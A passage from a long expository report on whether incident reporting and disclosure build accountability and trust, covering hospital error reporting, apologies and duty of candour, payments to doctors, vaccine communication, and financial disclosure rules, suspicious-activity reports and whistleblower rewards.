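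The Swedish managers thought so, and English trusts that told staff about changes did receive slightly more reports. But neither finding shows what would happen if a hospital started giving feedback. Denmark's air traffic controllers gained feedback and immunity from punishment at the same time, so their case doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either.

Recent research on how hospitals treat staff after an incident has rarely examined openness. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies, published since 2021, of health workers affected by such incidents. Forty measured the workers' distress or recovery, and 21 measured effects on their careers, such as wanting to quit. Only one examined whether staff were open with patients about what had happened. None followed staff over time to see whether a supportive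 response made them more likely to report incidents or speak up.

The review covered only research on staff who had been through an incident, so there may be trials of feedback elsewhere, but their absence from the review is still striking. Staff at supportive hospitals were generally less distressed. That is a good reason to support people after a mistake, but it doesn't show that they will report the next one.

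A trial would not be difficult to design. A hospital could randomly choose half of its wards to receive a personal reply to every report within two weeks and a monthly list of repairs. The other wards would get the automatic thank-you message that irritated the Finnish staff. Researchers would then look for harm events in patients' records and compare the share that staff had reported in each group.

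### Have hospitals become more open?

The Swedish interviews suggest that some staff now discuss mistakes more freely with one another. Evidence that hospitals have become more open with outsiders is harder to find. Most American hospitals show they meet federal safety requirements through approval by an accreditor, a private body that inspects them. Accreditors told HHS OIG that they focused on how hospitals used information about incidents, and would not specifically examine how hospitals collected it unless they saw signs of a problem. An accreditor could therefore approve a hospital without noticing that its staff reported almost nothing.

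In 2012 the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services recommended that two federal health agencies create a list of events for hospital staff to consider reporting, and both agreed. Thirteen years later it was still asking the same agencies to settle on common definitions of harm. It also recommended that government inspectors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track harm and learn from it. The agency that runs Medicare neither accepted nor rejected this recommendation, and the inspector general's office closed it in November 2025 with no action taken.

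For a time, England gave the public more information by publishing incident counts for each trust. NHS England issued the last official statistics from the old system in October 2022, according to its *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)*, and now publishes quarterly statistics from the new one. But patients could not have used the old figures to choose a safer hospital, because reporting rates were only weakly related to other measures of quality.

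### Why hospitals seem to have learned less than airlines

Incident reporting in hospitals may look worse than in aviation partly because researchers have checked it against patients' records. Nobody knows how much of aviation's improvement is due to reporting, and pilots near Washington also reported only a small share of close encounters.

The real differences seem to depend less on the number of reports, which is the popular explanation, than on who handles them. No team could read 3 million reports a year with the care that NASA's analysts can give to about 100,000, but most of the work is local. In England, 1.1 million reports a year came to only about 20 a day for each of the 148 trusts. A trust with a few full-time investigators could at least sort through that many and pick out the most serious. Instead, the job often falls to unit managers with many other duties. Finnish managers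 also complained that their software was slow and had room for only two medicines even when an error involved more.

Vague definitions make the sorting harder. Under LFPSE, an incident is anything unexpected or unintended that "could have or did lead to patient harm", which could include both a late meal for a diabetic patient and an operation on the wrong leg. Many American hospitals, by contrast, have defined harm so narrowly that staff left out events that mattered. Howell and colleagues suggest asking staff to report a few precisely defined kinds of incident nationally, as Hong Kong does. This would give analysts fewer and more comparable reports, but staff might ignore a new danger that wasn't on the list.

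Hierarchy is probably a more serious obstacle. A nurse may have to report a senior doctor's mistake to a manager who depends on that doctor, and a manager who investigates their own unit has a reason to play down its faults. Anonymous reporting only partly solves this. In an earlier survey by Koskiniemi and colleagues, a fifth of users did not trust the software to keep them anonymous, and some managers who handled reports wanted to know who had written them so they could ask questions. An outside go-between like NASA, which can question reporters without naming them to managers, would avoid this dilemma, at least for reports about senior staff.

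Medicine also lacked an equivalent of the NTSB for many years. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* notes that the UK and Norway have since set up independent national bodies to investigate failures in health care. These bodies can question people whom a ward manager would not dare to challenge. But hospitals must still investigate most incidents themselves, and British public inquiries have already given them a rapidly growing number of recommendations. The national bodies will help only if hospitals have the time and money to act on their findings.

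### Learning instead of counting

Defenders of hospital reporting have a good answer to the low capture rates. They say these systems are meant to discover hazards, and a hospital can learn from a single report without knowing how often the same thing happens.

Some simple arithmetic supports them. If staff report a share p of incidents, and a hazard causes n incidents, the chance that at least one report reaches the system is

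1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose two drugs have nearly identical packaging and nurses across England confuse them 60 times in a year. Even if staff report only 5% of these mistakes, a national system has a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. This is a strong argument for a national system, because a single hospital where the mistake happened three times would have only a 14% chance.

The calculation assumes that each mistake has the same chance of being reported, but staff who don't regard a type of event as harm will never report it, however often it happens. American staff gave this as their main reason for not reporting, so hospitals also need to search patients' records. Somebody must then recognise the one useful report among a million others. Howell and colleagues think the most valuable information is in the written accounts, which are much harder to analyse than the menus, and they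 call for faster ways to search them.

If reporting systems exist for learning, it is fair to judge them by what hospitals have learned. The Swedish department that bought new equipment clearly benefited. But at an American hospital, only five of 40 reported harm events led to a policy change, so collecting more reports is unlikely to be the most urgent task. A hospital with a limited budget would probably do better to investigate a few dozen serious incidents thoroughly, tell staff what it changed, and check patients' records a year later to see whether the harm had stopped.

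## Do patients and the public trust institutions more when they are open?

The effect of openness on trust depends heavily on who discloses the information, who receives it, and whether the news is bad. Patients and passengers never see confidential incident reports, and many people expect that telling the public more would increase trust. Some hospitals now admit errors to the patients they harmed, the US government publishes what drug companies pay doctors, and health officials have to decide how frankly to discuss the drawbacks of vaccines.

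### Two views of openness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill disputed the link between openness and trust in her BBC lectures (O’Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*). British public bodies were then publishing league tables of schools and hospitals, and officials were demanding more and more records from teachers, doctors and police officers. O'Neill argued that trust should have been reviving if openness produced it, but people were telling pollsters that they trusted institutions less.

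O'Neill argues that deception damages trust, and that much secrecy involves no deception. Relatives trust one another without sharing their bank statements, and patients trust doctors partly because doctors keep secrets. Publishing more information does little to stop people from lying and may encourage evasion. For example, a head teacher who knows that a reference will become public may write something bland. Publishing more also leaves readers with many claims that they can't check. People are better at judging whom to trust when they can trace a claim to its source, ask questions and see whether the source keeps its promises. O'Neill therefore wanted professionals to account for their work to independent reviewers with enough time and experience to assess it.

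Others argue that people trust open institutions more because openness is evidence of honesty and makes wrongdoing harder to hide. For example, supporters of the American law on disclosure of payments to doctors saw it as a step towards stronger trust in the medical profession.

O'Neill's historical argument is weak. Trust could have fallen for many reasons while league tables were spreading, and O'Neill doubts that it fell. She points out that people who say they don't trust hospital consultants still want operations and get cross about delays. If polls are poor evidence that trust fell, they are also poor evidence that openness made it fall.

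Her account of how trust works is more useful because researchers can test it. It implies that openness should help when people can question the source and check the answers, but should do little good, or some harm, when they receive a large amount of information from a distant source. If openness earns trust by itself, it should help in both situations.

### When a doctor admits a mistake

A conversation between a doctor and a patient is close to the conditions O'Neill favours. In *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors* (2004), Mazor, Simon and colleagues reported an experiment with a random sample of 1,500 members of a New England health plan, 66% of whom replied. Each person read about a medical error, such as a doctor's failure to check for a penicillin allergy, and then a dialogue between the doctor and the patient. In half of the versions the doctor accepted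 responsibility and apologised, while in the others the doctor expressed regret but did neither.

Readers of the full disclosure trusted the doctor more, were more satisfied and were less likely to say they would change doctors. But their wish for legal advice fell in only one of the four combinations of error and injury.

The way an apology comes across may matter more than its wording. Wu, Huang and Stokes (2009), in *Disclosing medical errors to patients*, showed 200 volunteers from Baltimore videos of doctors disclosing errors, including a chemotherapy dose ten times too high. They found that viewers' ratings depended more on what they thought the doctor had said than on the actual words. When viewers thought the doctor had apologised and taken responsibility, 81% trusted the doctor, according to Adams (2009), in *Apologizing for medical errors may not stop you from being sued*. This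 does not prove that the apology produced the trust, since viewers who liked a doctor may have been more likely to think they had heard an apology.

A Korean study of hypothetical cases, *Evaluating the expected effects of disclosure of patient safety incidents*, found that disclosure multiplied by 2.66 the odds that people would return to the same doctor. If 30% would have returned without disclosure, for example, this would raise the share to about 53%. Disclosure also cut the odds of wanting to sue by 59%. But people were less likely to regard the event as an error when the doctor disclosed it. Disclosure can correct patients' unfair suspicions, but it could also discourage them from making justified complaints.

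Participants in these experiments always knew about the error, so the researchers were comparing a frank doctor with an evasive one. They did not test a third option that hospitals often have, which is to say nothing and hope the patient never finds out.

Suppose a patient's trust is 80 out of 100 before an error. It falls to 60 if the doctor admits the error, and to 40 if the patient discovers it after the doctor has hidden it. If d is the chance of discovery, average trust after hiding the error is

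80(1 − d) + 40d

This exceeds 60 whenever d is less than one half. A hospital that cared only about being trusted would therefore admit the errors patients were likely to notice and conceal the rest. The experiments give good reason to prefer a full apology to a vague one, but the case for telling patients about errors they would never discover must rest on their right to know and on the harm further treatment could do them if they are unaware of the error.

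### Admitting fault and offering money

In July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation when it found a medical error. Hospitals' lawyers had traditionally advised against admitting anything. Michigan's risk managers investigated injuries that staff, patients or lawyers reported to them. If they found no error, the hospital explained its conclusion and defended itself in court if necessary.

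Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error*, compared the hospital's records from 1995 to 2001 with those from the programme's start to 2007.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 hospital stays and outpatient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 hospital stays and outpatient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
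| Median years to resolve a claim | 1.36 | 0.95 | −30% |
| Monthly liability costs per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | −59% |

At this hospital, honesty did not lead to the predicted surge in lawsuits. The figures can't show that honesty caused the fall in claims, because the study had no comparison hospital and claims were declining across Michigan at the time. The hospital had over 25% fewer claims than its own actuaries had forecast, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group.

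No one asked the patients whether they trusted the hospital, either. Lawsuits could have fallen because patients appreciated its honesty, but also because it injured fewer people, paid injured patients before they sued, or was believed by their lawyers when it denied making an error. The hospital compensated about 32 claims a year under the programme, down from 53, and the share of claims that led to a payment fell from 50.5% to 42.8%. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise concerns that staff did not disclose every error.

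The programme does not seem to have discouraged staff from reporting incidents, although a report could lead to an admission of fault. Staff reported 2,660 incidents in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. Reporting had started to rise several years before the programme, so the programme may not have caused the increase. The hospital also gave doctors some protection by usually settling in its own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice cases.

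A later study in Massachusetts found more modest results than Michigan's, but they are more credible because the study had a comparison group. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared trends at four hospitals that adopted a similar programme with trends at hospitals that didn't. The rate of new claims fell at the participating community hospitals and at one of the two large teaching hospitals, but stayed flat at the comparison hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims*. Legal defence costs fell at both teaching hospitals. Most other trends did not change significantly, and none got worse.

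Most patients in such a programme receive an explanation but no money. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead* describes 989 incidents at six Massachusetts hospitals between 2013 and 2015. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) reported in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism About Communication-And-Resolution* that about 91% did not meet the criteria for compensation and only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. When the hospitals paid, the median payment was $75,000. Patients who won malpractice lawsuits nationally in 2015 received a median of about $225,000, but they may well have had worse injuries, so the difference does not show that the hospitals underpaid.

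The researcher Thomas Gallagher estimated that more than 200 American health care organisations were trying programmes of this kind by 2018, but he called their link to patient safety "largely theoretical". The programmes are also hard to carry out. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that 25 years of experience have shown how difficult it is to tell patients the truth reliably, partly because people tend to play down what went wrong and hope the problem will go away.

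### Can the law require candour?

England imposed a legal duty of candour on its National Health Service in 2014, after inquiries exposed serious failures of openness. Health care organisations must tell patients when care has seriously harmed them, apologise, and explain what they are doing to prevent a repeat. The Australian state of Victoria introduced a similar duty in 2022.

Few researchers have measured how these laws affect trust. Adams, Bowditch and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory Duty of Candour Following Serious Adverse*, report that their own systematic review found a lack of published evaluations, and that a review of the British policy was still under way. England's duty is therefore weak evidence that compulsory candour earns trust, though it may have had benefits that nobody has measured.

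In 2025, Adams and colleagues surveyed 72 people in Victoria and interviewed 13, some of whom had also taken the survey. About 61% of those surveyed had never heard of the duty, but 78% thought it useful. People with no experience of it found it reassuring that the law existed.

People who had been through an incident were less positive. Of 34 such people, 17 said that staff had not been open with them, and 11 said that they had. Eight of the 31 who answered a question about a meeting to discuss the incident were satisfied with it. In 21 of the 34 cases, the patient noticed the incident first.

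These figures don't show how often hospitals break the law, because the researchers recruited through patient networks and LinkedIn, which probably attracted people with grievances, and because some of the incidents were too minor for the duty to apply. The interviews are better evidence of why a legal duty might fail to build trust. One person said, "I don't know that an apology can be legally mandated." Others suspected that hospitals were protecting their reputations. An apology is evidence of good character partly because the person giving it could have stayed silent, so an apology required by law is weaker evidence.

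Earlier interviews with patients had suggested the same. *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals on the disclosure*, a synthesis of such research, found that patients trusted staff more when staff took responsibility, but welcomed apologies only when they seemed sincere. Some also wanted to know what the hospital had done to put things right. In Ireland, *Understanding what shapes patient and family experience of the open disclosure process* found that trust was very difficult to rebuild once staff had broken it. People who were not offered an acknowledgement described pursuing one until they got it.

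Unlike voluntary programmes, the law can give patients a claim on hospitals that would rather hide their errors. This increases accountability even if the hospital's apology sounds insincere.

### Publishing what companies pay doctors

At the end of September 2014, the US government launched Open Payments, a website that lists the payments and gifts doctors receive from makers of drugs and medical devices. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont already published such payments under their own laws, so people in the other 47 states got this information for the first time.

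Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They surveyed a national sample around the time of the release and again two years later, and studied the 1,388 people who named the same main doctor both times. Each person rated five statements, such as "My doctor is extremely thorough and careful", for a total trust score between 5 and 25.

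Relative to the three states, trust in people's own doctors fell by 0.56 points (about 2.7%) from an average of 20.5. That is equivalent to slightly more than half of patients lowering one of their five answers by one step. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points from about 15. Nationally, patients' satisfaction with their care and their ratings of their doctor's expertise did not change significantly.

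The researchers estimated that trust in people's own doctors fell by between 0.32 and 0.79 points, but this range is probably too narrow. Only 144 of the participants lived in the three comparison states, and the usual statistical methods tend to understate uncertainty with so few states. The study also left out people who had changed doctors, including any who left because they no longer trusted the old one. The estimate is good evidence against a large rise in trust, but weaker evidence of a fall.

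Only about 3% of patients knew whether their own doctor had taken any money. Most of those who lost trust must therefore have been reacting to something more general, perhaps news stories, which focused on the doctors who had received the most. The median doctor on the list received $201 in 2015. Kanter and colleagues worry that patients came to distrust doctors who had taken nothing.

Yet it can be fair for a patient to trust her doctor less without checking whether that doctor took payments, since about 65% of patients were seeing doctors who did. Suppose she would trust a doctor who takes payments 2 points less than one who doesn't. If she used to think there was a 20% chance that her doctor took them, she should already have subtracted 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. After learning that the chance is 65%, she should subtract 1.3 points in total, so her trust falls by 0.9.

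If every patient in her position then looked up their own doctor, average trust would stay the same. Doctors without payments would regain 1.3 points and those with payments would lose another 0.7, but the second group is larger, so the changes cancel out. A survey that reports only average trust therefore can't show whether patients know which doctors take money or suspect them all equally.

In the survey, people who knew that their doctor had received no payments scored 1.56 points higher than people who didn't know either way, which hints that checking helps. This result comes from a few dozen people at most, and doctors whom patients already trusted may have been more likely to tell them. Still, it suggests that doctors who take no money could help by telling their patients so, as Kanter and colleagues also propose.

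### Trust in officials and acceptance of vaccines

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many officials feared that discussing the vaccines' drawbacks would discourage people from getting vaccinated. The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested this in experiments with more than 13,000 people, half of them Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They reported in 2021 that openness about negative features "decreases acceptance but increases trust".

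The officials were therefore right about acceptance, but an agency that judged its messages only by how many people were willing to be vaccinated would have missed the gain in trust.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. Someone who decides against a vaccine after reading about a drawback may do so because they believe what officials told them, even though officials wanted them to take it. Whether the decision is a good one depends on the person. A healthy young adult might reasonably hesitate over a rare side effect that an 80-year-old should accept without much thought.

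The practical argument for frankness is that trust gained now will make people more willing to listen in the next emergency. That is plausible, but an experiment that measures reactions to a message can't show it. To test it, researchers would have to contact the same people months or years later and find out whether they had accepted another vaccine.

Withholding information can do harm too. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' communication about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that important information was missing. People can't always explain their own attitudes accurately, and the survey left out everyone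 the official messages had reassured. But the answers fit O'Neill's view that information helps only if people can make sense of it.

### Does open government win trust?

The broadest evidence comes from research on government. Wang and Guan's meta-analysis, *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust*, combined 436 estimates from 49 studies and found that transparency had a positive effect on citizens' trust, averaging 0.13. If this is a correlation, as is common in such work, differences in openness account for less than 2% of the variation in trust. The result is enough to reject the claim that openness generally destroys trust, but the effect is far too small to support the hope that openness will rebuild it.

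Even this modest link may overstate the effect of openness on trust when it is based on surveys, because people who like their government are likely to describe it as open whatever it publishes.

Some of the variation between studies depends on what information the government discloses. *Does public sector performance information impact stakeholders*, a meta-analysis of 75 studies, found that information about the performance of public bodies generally improved people's attitudes towards them. The effects tended to be stronger when the news was good and when it came from a third party. The finding about third parties supports O'Neill's preference for independent judges over institutions that publish figures about themselves.

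*Latent transparency and trust in government* describes two experiments in which researchers told some American adults about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, or about the data that agencies publish. People told about the Act trusted government agencies about the same as, or slightly less than, people who were told nothing. The researchers had expected trust to rise, because people might value the right to see government documents even if they dislike what the documents contain.

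This result is a problem for the view that openness by itself earns trust, since the participants learned about a right and received no bad news. It is less of a problem for O'Neill, who thinks trust grows when people check, for example by requesting a document and finding that an official told the truth. The participants had only heard about a law. We shouldn't expect a right to make people more trusting if they never use it, although it may still make officials more careful.

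### Candour, bad news and deserved distrust

One explanation fits most of these results, though none of the researchers set out to test it. People learn from a disclosure that something is wrong, and they may also learn that someone was honest enough to admit it. Trust rises if the honesty affects their opinion more than the bad news does.

Harmed patients often already know that something went wrong, so a doctor who explains it gets credit for honesty and loses little by confirming it. Health officials who describe a vaccine's side effects also get credit for honesty, and the bad news mainly reduces trust in the vaccine rather than in the officials. Companies have to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes the reports, so the doctors get no credit for honesty. Even doctors who took no payments come under suspicion.

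On this account, an institution gains most when it discloses a problem voluntarily and before others discover it. The account also implies that compulsory disclosure will often raise trust less than people hope, because the law requires honest and reluctant institutions to disclose the same things. Lawmakers may still have excellent reasons to require it.

Little is known about how long the effects last. The experiments with fictional doctors recorded people's reactions to a scenario, not to an injury they had to live with. The survey on payments found lower trust two years after publication, but had no measurements in between, so it can't show whether trust was recovering. Michigan's claims stayed low for years, but claims don't measure trust.

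People are right to trust an institution less when they learn something new about how far they can rely on it, provided their trust falls in proportion to the problem. It is hard to justify losing faith in a doctor over a $15 lunch, or in a doctor who refused the lunch.

Researchers could check whether the right doctors lost trust. After a disclosure, they could ask patients how much they trust their own doctor, and compare the answers for doctors who received large payments, small payments and none. If the disclosure helped patients place their trust well, the gap in trust between doctors with large payments and doctors with none would have widened, even if average trust fell.

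## Did disclosure make finance more accountable and more trusted?

Surveys can record how patients say they feel about a doctor. In finance, researchers can also see what people do with their money when they learn something new about a company or an adviser. American law gives them several kinds of disclosure to study:

| Instrument | Who informs whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Companies inform investors | Audited accounts, executives' pay and insiders' share dealing |
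| Auditor inspection | Government-backed inspectors check accounting firms | Faulty audits, without the clients' names |
| Suspicious-activity reports | Banks inform the Treasury | Totals only |
| Broker records | Firms and regulators inform customers | Complaints, settlements and penalties for each named broker |
| Whistleblower rewards | Employees and others inform regulators | Usually the size of the reward, but not who received it |

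Investors can use company accounts and broker records directly. Bank reports and whistleblowers' tips go to officials, so they can affect public trust only if people notice the results.

### Do investors value compulsory accounts?

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to publish regular accounts since 1934. Thirty years later, the economist George Stigler asked whether the securities laws had helped investors. He compared shares newly issued in the 1920s, before the laws, with shares newly issued around 1950. In both periods, the shares did about a fifth worse than the market in their first year. Stigler concluded that the regulators had achieved little.

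Critics found errors in Stigler's data, but a deeper problem was that he had no comparison group of companies exempt from the law. Without one, he could not separate the law's effects from those of the major changes in the American economy between the 1920s and the 1950s.

Congress made such a comparison possible in 1964, when it extended the disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers instead of on an exchange. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared these companies with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation, which already had to follow the rules.

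Shares in the over-the-counter companies that had the most to change gained about 3.5% more than those in the comparison group in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. Between the law's first proposal and the day it took effect, they gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more. The short-term figure is smaller but more convincing, because fewer other events could have affected share prices in a few weeks.

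Share prices also reflect the cost of preparing accounts, so investors evidently expected the benefits to exceed it. This weakens the argument that companies will disclose whatever investors want even when no law requires it. These companies had been free to publish more, and their shareholders would apparently have gained if they had.

The gain to society may have been smaller than the gain to shareholders, because part of what shareholders gained may have been money that accounts stopped executives from secretly taking for themselves. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from such transfers, but they think the rules also made managers concentrate on shareholders' interests. Either explanation means that managers had become more accountable.

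Few studies of disclosure rules have such a good comparison group. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, reviewed the research and found relatively little evidence on cause and effect. They also found little evidence on how the rules affect companies' behaviour or the market as a whole. Market-wide evidence matters because one company's accounts can help investors judge its rivals, or draw money away from them. A study of the regulated companies alone would miss both effects.

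### Inspecting the auditors

Accounts are useful only if they are accurate, and auditors are supposed to check that they are. But the company pays its auditor, and an auditor who objects to the company's figures may lose a client. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect accounting firms. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

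Some foreign governments refused to let US audit inspectors in. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux used these refusals to compare auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

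More warnings don't necessarily mean better audits, since a nervous auditor may also warn about healthy companies. But the accounts themselves improved too, which suggests that inspection did more than make auditors cautious. The main doubt is that the countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways that affect audits.

In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reported that US share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after inspections began. The new regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so a general change in the market is unlikely to explain this. Investors who react more to the same kind of news probably find it more believable. This is some of the best evidence that oversight can increase trust, although professional traders may account for most of the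 effect.

### Brokers with a public record

BrokerCheck, a free public website, lists past customer complaints and penalties against American brokers. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used its records to follow the country's financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They reported in 2019 that about 7% had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Customers who checked the website could therefore avoid a good deal of risk.

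Employers did punish misconduct. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after it, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. In total, about 72 of every 100 advisers caught either kept their jobs or soon returned to the industry. Those who found new jobs took a pay cut of about 10% and tended to join firms that employed more people with similar records.

Misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly or less educated residents. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in customers who are unlikely to check an adviser's history, while others keep a clean record to attract those who do. If so, public records can protect customers who check them while dishonest advisers still find plenty of customers who don't.

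The study can't show how much misconduct there would be without BrokerCheck, because every adviser was subject to it. The records are also imperfect because some firms settle weak complaints to avoid the cost of fighting them, and brokers can ask arbitrators to have complaints erased.

### Why banks may report too much

Hospital staff and pilots often report too little, but banks may report too much. An American bank must generally file a suspicious-activity report if it spots a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) stores the reports for police and other investigators. One bank filed a report on Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. A bank can face a large fine for failing to report, but it faces no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

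Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled what a bank will do under such rules. The bank screens each transfer and sees either a warning sign or nothing unusual. It then reports the transfer or stays silent. The government fines it only if it stayed silent about a transfer that investigators later prove to be money laundering. The bank reports if

β × I × F > c

where β is the chance that the transfer is laundering, I is the chance that investigators will discover laundering the bank did not report, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing a report.

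Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its screening is right 90% of the time:

| What the bank sees | Laundering | Legal | Chance of laundering (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Nothing unusual | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |

Let I be 5% and c be $50. The bank will report a transfer with a warning sign if the fine is above $12,000, and a transfer with nothing unusual about it if the fine is above $892,000.

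The fine must also be high enough to make screening worthwhile. If screening costs $3.60 per transfer, the bank spends $36,000 on screening and $54,000 on filing 1,080 reports. This avoids an average of 4.5 fines (5% of the 90 laundering transfers it reports), so each fine must be at least $20,000.

Any fine between $20,000 and $892,000 therefore produces useful reports. But if the government raises the fine to $1 million, the bank reports all 10,000 transfers. If investigators can examine only 540 reports, the increase cuts the number of launderers they catch from 45 to about five, which is what they would catch by picking transfers at random.

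Takáts suggests lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, when the fine is $1 million, not reporting an unremarkable transfer costs the bank $56 on average, while reporting it costs $50. A $10 fee would raise the cost of reporting to $60, and the bank would go back to reporting only transfers with warning signs.

The model also implies, surprisingly, that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators will then look harder for it, so banks will fear any given fine more. If the variable I doubled to 10%, a fine of $446,000 would be enough to make the bank report everything.

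### Do all these reports catch criminals?

Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2025 financial year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, which are required above $10,000 whether or not the transaction looks suspicious. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to access only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

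In the model, a report is only a yes or a no. A real report includes names and a written account, and investigators can search millions of them for a suspect they already have in mind. American tax investigators seem to use reports mainly this way. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened involved a main suspect who appeared in a financial report, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with one. An extra report does little harm when investigators search by name, but more when someone has to read the reports to find new suspects.

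Takáts found some support for the model in American data. Fines and reports rose steeply from the late 1990s, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, particularly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Takáts had no comparison country.

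A European study of 28 countries, *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025), combined figures on bank reports from 2006 to 2014 with convictions up to 2016. Reports per person rose by almost 240% in the average country. Countries with more reports had more convictions, and convictions rose as reports did. But the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for fixed differences between countries and the general upward trend.

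International evaluators have used the number of reports as a measure of success, which is hard to defend given this result. The reports may still be useful, because the conviction figures have gaps and investigators also use reports to catch tax evaders and fraudsters or to recover stolen money, which may not lead to a conviction for laundering.

Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks can improve their reporting. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) found that banks filed more reports after officials inspected them, and that the increase was not mainly in low-quality reports. This counts against the simple claim that pressure leads to over-reporting, but not against the model, in which moderate pressure helps and only excessive pressure backfires. Inspectors can also tell a bank that its reports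 are poor, whereas fines for failing to report only encourage it to file more.

American regulators are now moving partly towards Takáts's advice. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposed rules that would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated mistakes, so a bank would have less to fear from missing a single transfer. Investigators are less keen on cutting the number of reports by raising the dollar thresholds. Doubling the thresholds would have reduced suspicious-activity reports by 21% in 2018, and law enforcement agencies told GAO they were worried about losing evidence.

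This system makes banks accountable to the government but gives their customers little reason for trust. A bank may not tell customers that it has reported them, so they can't challenge the report. In September 2026, regulators clarified that a bank may discuss the underlying facts, for example by explaining that it closed an account because of suspected fraud.

### Paying people to speak up

Whistleblowers can expose frauds that never appear in a company's accounts. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They reported in 2010 that employees had exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading.

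In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result. A reward can make up for this. Under a long-standing federal law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The law applies to much of health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries.

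That difference may have other causes, such as health workers' concern for patients, but it is large enough to make rewards look promising. Since 2010, the SEC has offered whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. FinCEN has had a similar programme since 2021. It assessed 198 new tips and referrals in 2025, but was not yet taking applications for rewards because it had not finished the rules.

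Aviation regulators encourage reports by limiting punishment, whereas a financial whistleblower gets paid only if someone else gets punished. Such rewards suit deliberate fraud, which a company won't correct just because somebody points it out. They would work badly for honest mistakes, because colleagues would have a reason to hide them from one another.

### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

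Financial advisers often earn more if a client buys one product instead of another. Regulators commonly require them to disclose this, in the hope that clients will allow for the bias. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether disclosure has that effect, in an experiment using a jar of coins.

Participants estimated how much money the jar held and earned more if they were accurate. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high. Only some of the participants advised by the second group learned how their adviser was paid.

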